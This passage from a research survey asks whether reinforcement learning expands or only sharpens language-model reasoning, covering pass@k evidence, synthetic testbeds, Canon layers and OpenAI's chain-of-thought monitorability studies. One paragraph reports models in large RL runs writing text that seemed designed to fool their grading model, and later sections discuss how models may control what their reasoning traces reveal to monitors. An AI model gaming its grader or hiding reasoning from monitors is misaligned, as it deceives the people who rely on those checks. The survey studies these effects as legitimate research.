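| Sun and colleagues | task and RL problems | 4 billion | yes, by the developer | pass@128 before RL, accuracy after | expansion, with one failure |
| Zhang and colleagues | every stage | 100 million | no, but worked solutions in pretraining | pass@128, every step checked | expansion beyond the pretraining range, sharpening within it |
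| Shen and colleagues | every stage | 20–680 million | yes | pass@16, move probabilities | mostly flat pass@16, some unlikely moves promoted |
| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | every stage | 1 and 4 billion | with and without | pass@32 | expansion without SFT, sharpening with it |
| Qi and colleagues | every stage | 1 and 4 billion | yes | pass@16 | expansion |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | every stage | – | no | pass@1,024 before RL, pass@16 after | expansion |

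Several of these studies found both outcomes, sometimes with the same starting model. The useful question is therefore what decides the outcome.

### Room left by pretraining

Zhang and colleagues argue that the studies disagree because they tested different kinds of task. Those that found RL only sharpens existing abilities used mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while those that found it adds new abilities used synthetic tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

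Other evidence fits this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before RL and correctly after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5%. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Karan and Du (2025) came close to GRPO's results on MATH-500 without any training, by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution. By contrast, *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a vision-language model on mazes and found that, beyond a certain complexity, the base model solved none in 512 tries. After RL, the model could manage paths of about six steps, up from two, and solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.

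The chess results only partly fit this explanation. The smallest model's pass@16 rose sharply early in RL, but the larger models' pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, even though they still had puzzles left to solve. Yue and colleagues' held-out problems also left room for improvement that RL did not fill. Room for improvement is almost by definition necessary for RL to expand what a model can solve, but it is not sufficient.

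### Difficulty of the RL problems

Zhang and colleagues' other condition is that the RL problems must be hard but not out of reach. Their evidence is unusually clean because their four RL runs differed only in problem difficulty. The condition also explains why Sun and colleagues' model never learned the PREPEND puzzles. It may explain the flat chess curves too, since 70% of the RL puzzles were easy. A chess run with harder puzzles would test this.

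Results from the symbol-rewriting task also fit this pattern. Abdulsalam and colleagues drew 60% of their RL problems from the easiest of five levels and 20% from each of the next two. With 1,024 tries, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of test problems at the easiest level, 18.75% and 6.25% at the next two, and none at the two hardest. After RL, the model solved problems at those two levels within 16 tries, though it had never trained on them.

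But Yue and colleagues' own RL run is a serious exception. It trained on many problems that the base model usually failed but occasionally solved, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, yet pass@256 did not rise. One possible reason is that generated problems share a few operations, so practice on one helps with all the others. Competition problems often each need a different idea, so practice on one may help little with others.

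### Earlier SFT and the length of training

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* attributes sharpening to the SFT that usually comes before RL, but that explanation doesn't hold in general. Most of the mathematical models that Yue and colleagues tested went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT, and still sharpened. The models of Yuan, Sun and Qi and their colleagues had been through SFT and still gained new abilities.

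The results better fit a narrower claim, that RL finds little new when the model has already learned solutions to the questions used for RL. The runs that sharpened in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* had this overlap, and those in *Echo Chamber* nearly did, while Qi and colleagues avoided it and found expansion. If so, SFT matters because it leaves less for RL to add. Training "without SFT" can also still include similar data, as in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, where the pretraining text included FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers.

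*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) instead proposes that the results differ because of how long the models were trained. It argues that RL first concentrates on answers the model is already likely to give, which can narrow the model's range, and expands that range only after prolonged training. This fits the late gains on the factory puzzles and in symbol rewriting, but not the long runs by Yue and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, in which pass@k at the largest k fell as training went on. However, both groups trained repeatedly on a fixed set of questions, so overfitting may have hidden any later expansion.

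### The value of k

Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 20%. Pass@16 rises from 8% to 97%, which looks like a new ability. But pass@1,024 was already above 99% before RL, so by that measure RL only made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve.

In the Qwen3-14B run that *What Broke & Why* describes, the RL model was about 4.8 points ahead of its base with 4 to 16 tries, but 3.4 points behind with 64. Anyone who had stopped at 16 tries, as Qi and colleagues did, would have reported that RL expanded the model's abilities.

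Lucky guesses are more common when k is very large. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that they can close the gap between a base model and its RL version without reflecting real ability. But the choice of k cannot explain the whole dispute, because Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both tested k up to 1,024 and reached different conclusions.

Averages hide some of the changes on individual problems at any k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through RL. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but this gain was increasingly offset by other problems that the model could no longer solve. Some of these changes are probably chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.3% of tries, it has a 46% chance of failing all 256, and in a second 256 tries it would solve the problem more often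 than not, without any training.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) avoids this error by using one set of samples to sort the problems and another to measure pass@k. It predicts that losses at large k fall mainly on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. If so, a study's conclusion about whether RL adds new abilities depends partly on how many such problems its benchmark contains.

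### What counts as new

The studies define a new ability differently. For Yuan and colleagues, and in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it means solving deeper problems made of familiar operations. In Zhang and colleagues' test of transfer from zoo problems to school problems, it means doing the same arithmetic in different words. Yue and colleagues ask only whether the base model could ever have produced a right answer. Shen and colleagues count some chess moves as discoveries even though their probability started just below 5%, and Yue and colleagues' test would treat these as sharpening. Much of the conflict between the two studies may therefore come from these different definitions.

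Symbol rewriting allows a stricter test of whether an ability is new, because the researchers could check every step against the known rules. One rule replaces "ae" with "c", and another replaces "bc" with "a". Pretraining showed only steps that used a single rule. After RL, the model could combine both rules to go from "bae" to "a" in one step. Such combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so it did not directly favour valid shortcuts over invalid ones.

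The shortcuts were useful because the model could write at most 256 tokens, and the ordinary solutions to harder problems did not fit. The pretrained model's failure in 1,024 tries therefore shows only that it could not solve the hardest problems within that limit. Given more tokens, it might have solved some of them one rule at a time. RL clearly produced a more compact procedure, but this does not show that RL made unsolvable problems solvable.

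Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers also produced shortcuts, but many of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by the way GRPO uses failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ answers to a problem are right, and a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the right answers and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of the answers that contain it gives a total push proportional to

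$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right, and an invalid step appears in one right answer and four wrong ones. The step gets 1/2 − 4/6, or about −0.17, so GRPO discourages it, whereas fine-tuning on the correct answers would teach the model to repeat it. This difference could help explain why RL beat rejection fine-tuning in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

The chess and text results also seem to differ on how early RL becomes useful. This is partly because the chess study tested whether the same compute would have done more in pretraining, whereas *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compared each checkpoint before and after RL. Problem difficulty probably explains some of the remaining difference, since the large early gains on text were on the easier GSM8K problems.

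### The coverage principle

Most of these explanations depend on how likely a right answer was before RL. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theory of how pretraining determines that. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ in the training data, and $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ its probability under the trained model. The *coverage profile* is

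$$\text{Cov}_N(\hat\pi)=\Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $y$ is drawn from the data. It is the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely. Despite the name, a low value is good.

Good coverage limits how far pass@k can fall below the data's own success rate. Suppose all the data's answers to a question are right and the model gives each one at least $1/M$ of its probability in the data. Each try then succeeds with probability at least $1/M$, so the chance that all $N$ tries fail is at most $(1-1/M)^N$, which is below $e^{-N/M}$. More generally, if $\text{Cov}_M\le\tfrac12$ and $N\ge 2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, pass@N falls short of the data's success rate by at most $\text{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$. For example, if 5% of the data's answers are at least 100 times less likely under the model than in the data, 922 tries bring the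 model within 6 points of the data. Conversely, for any model there is some task on which $N$ tries fall short by at least half of $\text{Cov}_{2N}$. This is a worst case, and poor coverage may do less harm on a particular task.

The main theorem says that next-token prediction improves coverage even though its objective never mentions it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model that gives $n$ training examples the highest probability, chosen from a family $\Pi$ that contains the true data distribution. For $N\ge 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

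$$\text{Cov}_N(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{1}{\log N}\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N(\Pi,\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\}+\frac{\log\mathcal N(\Pi,c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\mathcal N(\Pi,\varepsilon)$ is the number of models needed to approximate every member of the family to within $\varepsilon$ in log-probability, which measures how rich the family is. With more data, the model badly underweights fewer answers, and answers underweighted by a large factor become rare soonest. The bound does not depend explicitly on the length of an answer. By contrast, the excess loss summed over a whole answer can grow in proportion to its length, so it may be large even when coverage is good.

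Loss can also fall while coverage gets worse. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer to find paths through generated graphs. In the training data, 90% of the examples followed one rule and 10% followed another, and the model couldn't learn to tell which rule applied. The loss kept falling, but coverage got worse in the second half of training as the model lost the rarer rule. At large N, pass@N followed coverage more closely than loss. Similarly, in chess, pretraining loss predicted pass@1 after RL better than it predicted pass@k after SFT.

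The theory doesn't fully explain RL, because it describes a model that samples repeatedly and never changes. During RL, success on one problem can raise the chance of success on another. Sun and colleagues' model solved none of its factory puzzles in 128 tries but learned them after a warm-up with partial credit. In the arrow-following task, the model reached the right end about half the time on long chains but learned almost nothing from them. A high pass@k on the target problems is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for RL to work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal conditions for RL are not known.

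### When surprising results appear

Pass@k measured before RL can also show which findings about RL are likely to generalise. Wu and colleagues use it in *Mirage or Method?* to measure *model–task alignment*, meaning how well a model already suits a task. Besides random and wrong rewards, they tested several other shortcuts that had worked surprisingly well elsewhere. One trains the model on a single problem. Another trains it only on its wrong answers, making them less likely. A third trains it on the test questions without their solutions and rewards whichever answer it gives most often.

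The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic, with a range over three choices of the single problem. SynLogic is a set of generated logic puzzles. Operation is the set of puzzles, all about operations, that random rewards had helped Qwen solve.

| Model and test | Suits the model? | Before RL | Standard RL | One problem | Wrong answers only | Majority vote |
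|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | yes | 40.8 | 71.0 | 58.7–65.2 | 68.7 | 62.1 |
| Llama, Operation | yes | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2–73.6 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | no | 32.5 | 38.6 | 30.3–33.1 | 36.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | no | 1.5 | 42.6 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | no | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The shortcuts recovered much of the benefit of RL on tasks the model was already good at, but almost none of it on SynLogic, where standard RL still worked well. Learning only from right answers raised Qwen's SynLogic score to 24.8%, so much of what a model learns on an unfamiliar task comes from its rare correct answers. Training on a single logic puzzle helped if the model initially solved it at least once in 16 tries, but the model improved only on puzzles of the same type.

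Llama on MATH-500 does not follow the rule. Training with majority voting raised its score by 8.7 points, more than standard RL did, although majority voting had the advantage of training on the test questions. The boundary between the groups is also blurry. Before training, majority voting over 16 answers gave Llama 46.3% on MATH-500 and Qwen 46.0% on Operation, yet only Qwen on Operation counts as well aligned. One model was a base model and the other had already been post-trained, so differences between them may not come from pretraining.

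Wu and colleagues report accuracy after RL rather than pass@k, so their results can't show whether RL sharpened existing abilities or added new ones. The results do show why conclusions about RL drawn from Qwen on mathematics should not be generalized.

### Where the studies agree

Every study that varied pretraining found that the results of RL depended on it. A small share of school problems in the pretraining data determined whether arithmetic skills transferred, and pretraining loss predicted how well chess models played after RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that which shortcuts RL could later build depended on how often the pretraining examples shortened a string rather than lengthening it.

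The three studies that varied both data and model size (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Qi and colleagues, and the chess study) also found that the gains from RL depended more on relevant data than on model size, although larger models often had higher final scores.

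## What a small testbed can show about a large model

Nearly all the controlled evidence comes from models with at most a few billion parameters, and the most tightly controlled experiments use the smallest of these models. How well the evidence applies to a large model depends on whether someone uses it to argue that something is possible, that a universal claim is false, that an effect has a certain direction, or that an effect has a certain size.

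### From possibility to size

Ye and colleagues' 124-million-parameter model solved arithmetic problems with more operations than any in its training data, so next-token prediction on worked solutions can give a transformer that ability. The small model is itself an example, so this conclusion doesn't depend on whether it resembles a larger one. When Puduppully and colleagues retrained it, they got much lower scores on the longest problems, but the conclusion still holds because it requires only a score well above chance.

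A single success can also refute the claim that such successes never happen. Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic models are a counterexample to the claim that RL cannot make a model solve problems it almost never solved before, because RL raised their pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points, with every step checked. This inference is a little less secure than the first, because Yue and colleagues were writing about current methods and large language models, and a network trained only on arithmetic stories is arguably outside their claim. The arithmetic result rules out the idea that GRPO by its nature prevents expansion, but it leaves open whether RL on Qwen with competition problems only sharpens abilities the model already has.

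Using a small model to infer the direction of an effect in a large one treats it as evidence about a different system. If $\Delta(N)$ is the effect of some change on a model with $N$ parameters, the inference needs $\Delta$ to have the same sign at both sizes, and nothing guarantees that. More pretraining tokens sped up RL in chess and in the mathematics run on ordinary text, but extra web pages made little difference to Qi and colleagues' models. The sign can also flip with size, as in *Echo Chamber*, where RL on the same mixture favoured code in the smaller models and prose in the larger ones.

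The size of an effect is the hardest finding to carry over to a large model. In Zhang and colleagues' testbed, the share of school problems needed in pretraining dropped from about 1% to 0.1% once those problems came in every length. A threshold that changes tenfold with the content of the examples is a poor guide to a web corpus. The chess law was meant to address this by modelling how the effect changes with scale, but its error still roughly tripled when Shen and colleagues used it to predict results at their largest model size from the smaller ones.

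Part of this ranking follows from logic. "The effect is about +5 points" implies "the effect is positive", so it can't be the more probable claim. A claim about the effect's direction in a large model also requires the effect to exist in that model, while a claim that the effect is possible does not.

### Why "cannot" travels badly

One small model that succeeds at a task is enough to show that small models can do it. Showing that they cannot is harder, because that claim covers every way of training a small model, and researchers have tried only a few. Even if the claim is true of small models, it may not hold for large ones, because their size may be the reason small models fail.

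Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who also worked on Ye and colleagues' study, gives an example in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026). The prompt has seven sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. After pretraining on 1 trillion tokens of web text, every model with 1.3 or 3 billion parameters scored within 5 points of that. The transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, which is what a model would score if it followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. Someone who tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters might have concluded that language models can't do the task, when those with 8 billion were starting to succeed at it.

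A large model's failure at a task also doesn't show that a smaller one would fail with the right training data. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025), Allen-Zhu trained transformers about the size of the smallest GPT-2 directly on chains of links. In one version of the task, they followed four links with 89% to 100% accuracy. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text, could barely follow two.

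In both tasks the model has to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. If it could write the link down first, the question would become two simple look-ups, as Allen-Zhu points out for the chain task. The failure at 8 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence about models that write reasoning traces, which this debate is mostly about.

Allen-Zhu also uses a small-model failure to explain why large models need reasoning skills before post-training. In an earlier experiment in the series, a model pretrained only on error-free solutions did not learn to correct its mistakes during fine-tuning unless fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. From this and the two-link results, Allen-Zhu recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining early. The advice may well be right, but the large runs did not test it because they all used the same web corpus. The small-model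 experiment shows that post-training can come too late to teach a skill, but it does not show that this always happens, and it involved fine-tuning rather than RL.

### The best case for testbeds: Canon layers

Part 4.1 studies architecture, the way a network is wired, and has no RL stage. Allen-Zhu mentions RL as a confound because it makes it unclear whether a gain came from pretraining, RL, chance or the architecture. The work matters here because it took a design found on synthetic tasks and tested it in real pretraining, which most testbed studies don't do.

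Academic groups typically compare architectures by pretraining models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. At that scale, changing only the random seed (which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data) moves benchmark scores by 2–4%, which can hide the 1–2% differences between architectures. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a group would need about 16 runs of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point difference at the 5% significance level, and few academic groups can pay for that many.

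Allen-Zhu's alternative is a set of five generated tasks, each meant to isolate one skill:

| Task | What the model has to do | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | find the item k links further along a scrambled chain | reasoning depth |
| Brevo | list everything that an item depends on, in a valid order | reasoning breadth |
| Capo | remember invented biographies | knowledge capacity |
| Mano | evaluate an expression modulo 23 in one go | using stored knowledge |
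| Lano | write strings that obey an ambiguous grammar | hierarchical structure |

For all of these except Capo, Allen-Zhu trained four model sizes at three levels of difficulty. Every architecture got the same data in the same order for the same number of steps, and the reported score is the best over several learning rates. The gaps between architectures are much larger than on ordinary benchmarks. In one setting of Depo, a standard transformer followed four links with 100% accuracy. Mamba2 and gated linear attention, which both compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, reached 69% and 3%.

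Results on synthetic tasks can be noisy too, though. In the hardest setting of another version of Depo, the largest transformer followed four links 33% of the time, while a narrower one with the same number of layers did so 89% of the time. A single comparison between two such runs would be unreliable, so Allen-Zhu relies on grids of sizes and difficulties. Because the training budget is fixed, Allen-Zhu interprets the scores as differences in how fast architectures learn a skill, not in what they could eventually learn.

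These tasks led to *Canon layers*. In a standard transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, a mechanism that can look anywhere in the text. A Canon layer adds a cheap connection to the nearest neighbours. If $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$, the layer replaces it with

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i\odot h_{t-i},$$

where the $w_i$ are learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies the lists of numbers entry by entry. With Canon layers at four places in each block, a transformer has only about 0.1% more parameters. On the synthetic tasks they increased reasoning depth two- to fourfold and reasoning breadth by 30%.

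The first test in real pretraining, at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, gave much less clear results than the word "validated" in the abstract of Part 4.1 suggests. Canon layers visibly helped some weak designs, but Allen-Zhu later wrote that for most others the gain was smaller than the variation between seeds. So Allen-Zhu ran a second test at Meta, with 64 pretraining runs at up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen of them compared ordinary transformers with and without Canon layers. In the table, the average covers 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU. The last column shows the share of tokens the Canon model saved in reaching the ordinary model's final MMLU score.

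| Parameters, tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates, and the Canon version had the higher average in all eight matched pairs. The pairs share a seed and data order, so they are not independent trials, but the direction looks solid. Other predictions from the synthetic tasks held up. With Canon layers, gated linear attention narrowed its gap with a more elaborate design to within 0.3 points. The fixed-memory designs were also worse at retrieving information. When 500 tokens of unrelated text separated five stated birth years, transformers recalled the right one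 at least 99.5% of the time, while the fixed-memory designs did so about 72% to 98% of the time. The one clear exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2, which lost 2 to 3 points on MMLU when Canon layers were added.

The synthetic results gave no way to predict the size of the gain in large models. Canon layers increased reasoning depth two- to fourfold on the synthetic tasks, but raised the large models' benchmark average by only about one point. These are different quantities, and on the two-link question, the closest real counterpart to reasoning depth, most models did no better than guessing. The large runs therefore confirmed that Canon layers help, but couldn't test whether the layers deepen reasoning.

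Some doubts remain even about the direction of the effect. The Canon transformers also used a different encoding of word order, so the comparison tests both changes together. The same person designed the tasks, the layers and the test. Most importantly, one well-documented success does not show how often the synthetic tasks predict correctly. Before trusting the next prediction, readers would need to know how many designs, if any, did well on these tasks but later failed in real pretraining.

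Small testbeds clearly cost less. By Allen-Zhu's figures, a synthetic run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000, or roughly $100,000. The budget for the 64 large runs would have covered tens of thousands of small ones.

### Four objections

Goedecke's complaint about letter puzzles was partly that the models were too small to reason, and some abilities may appear only at scale. The two-link question looks like an example. Allen-Zhu replies that such abilities appear late because web text has few examples of them, mixed in with everything else. With plenty of examples, including some of medium difficulty, the ability appears in a model with under 100 million parameters. This is a good reply to the claim that the skill itself requires a large network, but it doesn't show that a large model learns the skill the same way.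 A model trained on millions of biographies, proofs and programs may combine what it learns from all of them into something no one thought to generate, which a testbed with one source of data can't reproduce.

Davis's central complaint about iGSM was that real reasoning depends on language and on knowing how the world works. Designers can add some knowledge to a testbed. Mano, for example, requires a model to recall entries from memorised arithmetic tables and combine them. In another controlled experiment that Allen-Zhu describes, models that could recall stored facts still struggled to compare them unless they wrote them down first. Researchers can therefore use a testbed to study how knowledge and reasoning interact, at least when the knowledge is a table of facts. To study knowledge of how the world works, such as knowing that a farmer who sells milk has less of it, they need real text,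 and then they can no longer check every step.

Most real tasks also lack an exact checker, and this changes what RL teaches. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, mentions a few cases from OpenAI's largest RL runs in which a model's final response contained text that seemed designed to fool the model grading it. RL with a perfect checker will never produce that behaviour. But a researcher could reward answers through a deliberately faulty checker and keep the exact one for measurement. Puduppully and colleagues' audit of right answers with invalid steps shows how much a weak check can miss. The objection therefore applies to existing experiments more than to the method. A testbed may even be the best place to study faulty rewards, because the researcher knows what the right reward would have been.

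The last objection is that the designer decides in advance what counts as a skill. Allen-Zhu leaves out generalisation to longer problems because it varies too much between seeds, while Ye and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and many others treat it as the main test of reasoning. Two careful designers can therefore build testbeds on which different models do best. The usual reply is that ordinary benchmarks involve the same kind of choice, less openly. For example, one popular test hides an odd sentence about a "magic number" in a long text. In Allen-Zhu's large runs, all 24 configurations scored above 99% on it at 500 tokens, but the same models' scores varied widely when the hidden facts were ordinary birth years. In a testbed, the choice is written down in the generator, so a critic can change it and run the experiment again. The choice can still be a bad one, and the only way to find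 out whether a generated skill matters is to look at tasks that the designer had no part in making, which was the purpose of the 64 runs.

### Varying the stages in large models

The alternative to a small testbed is to experiment on large models directly. OpenAI has done this to study *monitorability* rather than reasoning ability. Monitorability is how well a second model can tell from a model's reasoning trace whether the first is, for example, cheating. The experiments are relevant here for their design and for their findings about what each training stage contributes.

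*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, each then given RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. In the notation for attribution, the experiment varied $d$ and kept the RL recipe fixed. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its traces were easier to monitor. Since the RL data were the same, pretraining scale is a reasonable explanation for the difference between models. But the larger models were both deeper and wider, so the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and notes that the medium-sized one fell off the trend, possibly by chance. Small testbeds are meant to avoid this problem, since with so few models one odd run can change the apparent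 trend, and repeating a run at this scale takes a lot of compute.

Guan and colleagues studied the effect of RL by tracking monitorability through two of OpenAI's production runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable fall midway through the Codex run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the traces. These results show the effect of RL on two particular base models, but not how that effect would change with different pretraining, and the researchers stress that they have only two experiments.

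In a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that base models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without a written trace, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. They also report that RL and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what its trace reveals. Earlier in 2026, however, OpenAI had reported that this kind of control quickly decreases with more post-training. The two findings appear to conflict, but they may be compatible, since post-training includes more than RL and the studies used different models. Both studies used large models, so they did not need to extrapolate from small ones, but applying their results to another large model still requires extrapolation.

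Comparisons between released models are even weaker evidence. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower base perplexity later do better without writing out their reasoning, which agrees with Wang, Low and colleagues. But successive models differ in many ways besides perplexity, so the correlation alone doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

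OpenAI has also published the pretraining loss of its models over several years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz is probably right about where most of the visible gain came from, but equal loss does not mean equal base models. Two corpora can give the same average loss while one contains far more worked mathematics, and Chen and colleagues showed that loss can fall while coverage gets worse. If the later base models had been trained on more reasoning, RL would have had more to build on, possibly without any change in the loss. Mowshowitz also warns that scores depend on the choice of data and on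 the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the origin of the company's reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", which fits the sharpening view. His description deserves some weight because he saw the runs, but he reports no comparison between base models.

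Even a major success by a large model doesn't show whether pretraining or RL was responsible. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. No corpus contained a disproof, so the result refutes any claim that language models can only repeat solutions they have read. This is the second inference, the safest use of a single example against a general claim. But the result is only one value of $S(d, r)$, and attribution needs a difference between two. The proof is consistent with either of two explanations. The base model might have found the key idea once in a million samples, in which case RL made a rare event usable. Or it might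 have had no realistic chance until RL built up the necessary skills on easier problems.

To tell them apart, researchers outside the companies need the base model, its data and every stage in between. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, comes closest to providing all of these. The institute published the training data, the code and checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training and post-training for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions trained with RL directly from the base model. Anyone can search the corpus for a test problem, or go back to a checkpoint before mid-training, change the data and repeat the later stages. Testing a different pretraining corpus still requires pretraining from scratch. At Allen-Zhu's prices, pretraining the smaller model on roughly 6 trillion tokens would cost about half a million dollars, and a grid like the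 one Shen and colleagues used for chess has 36 cells.
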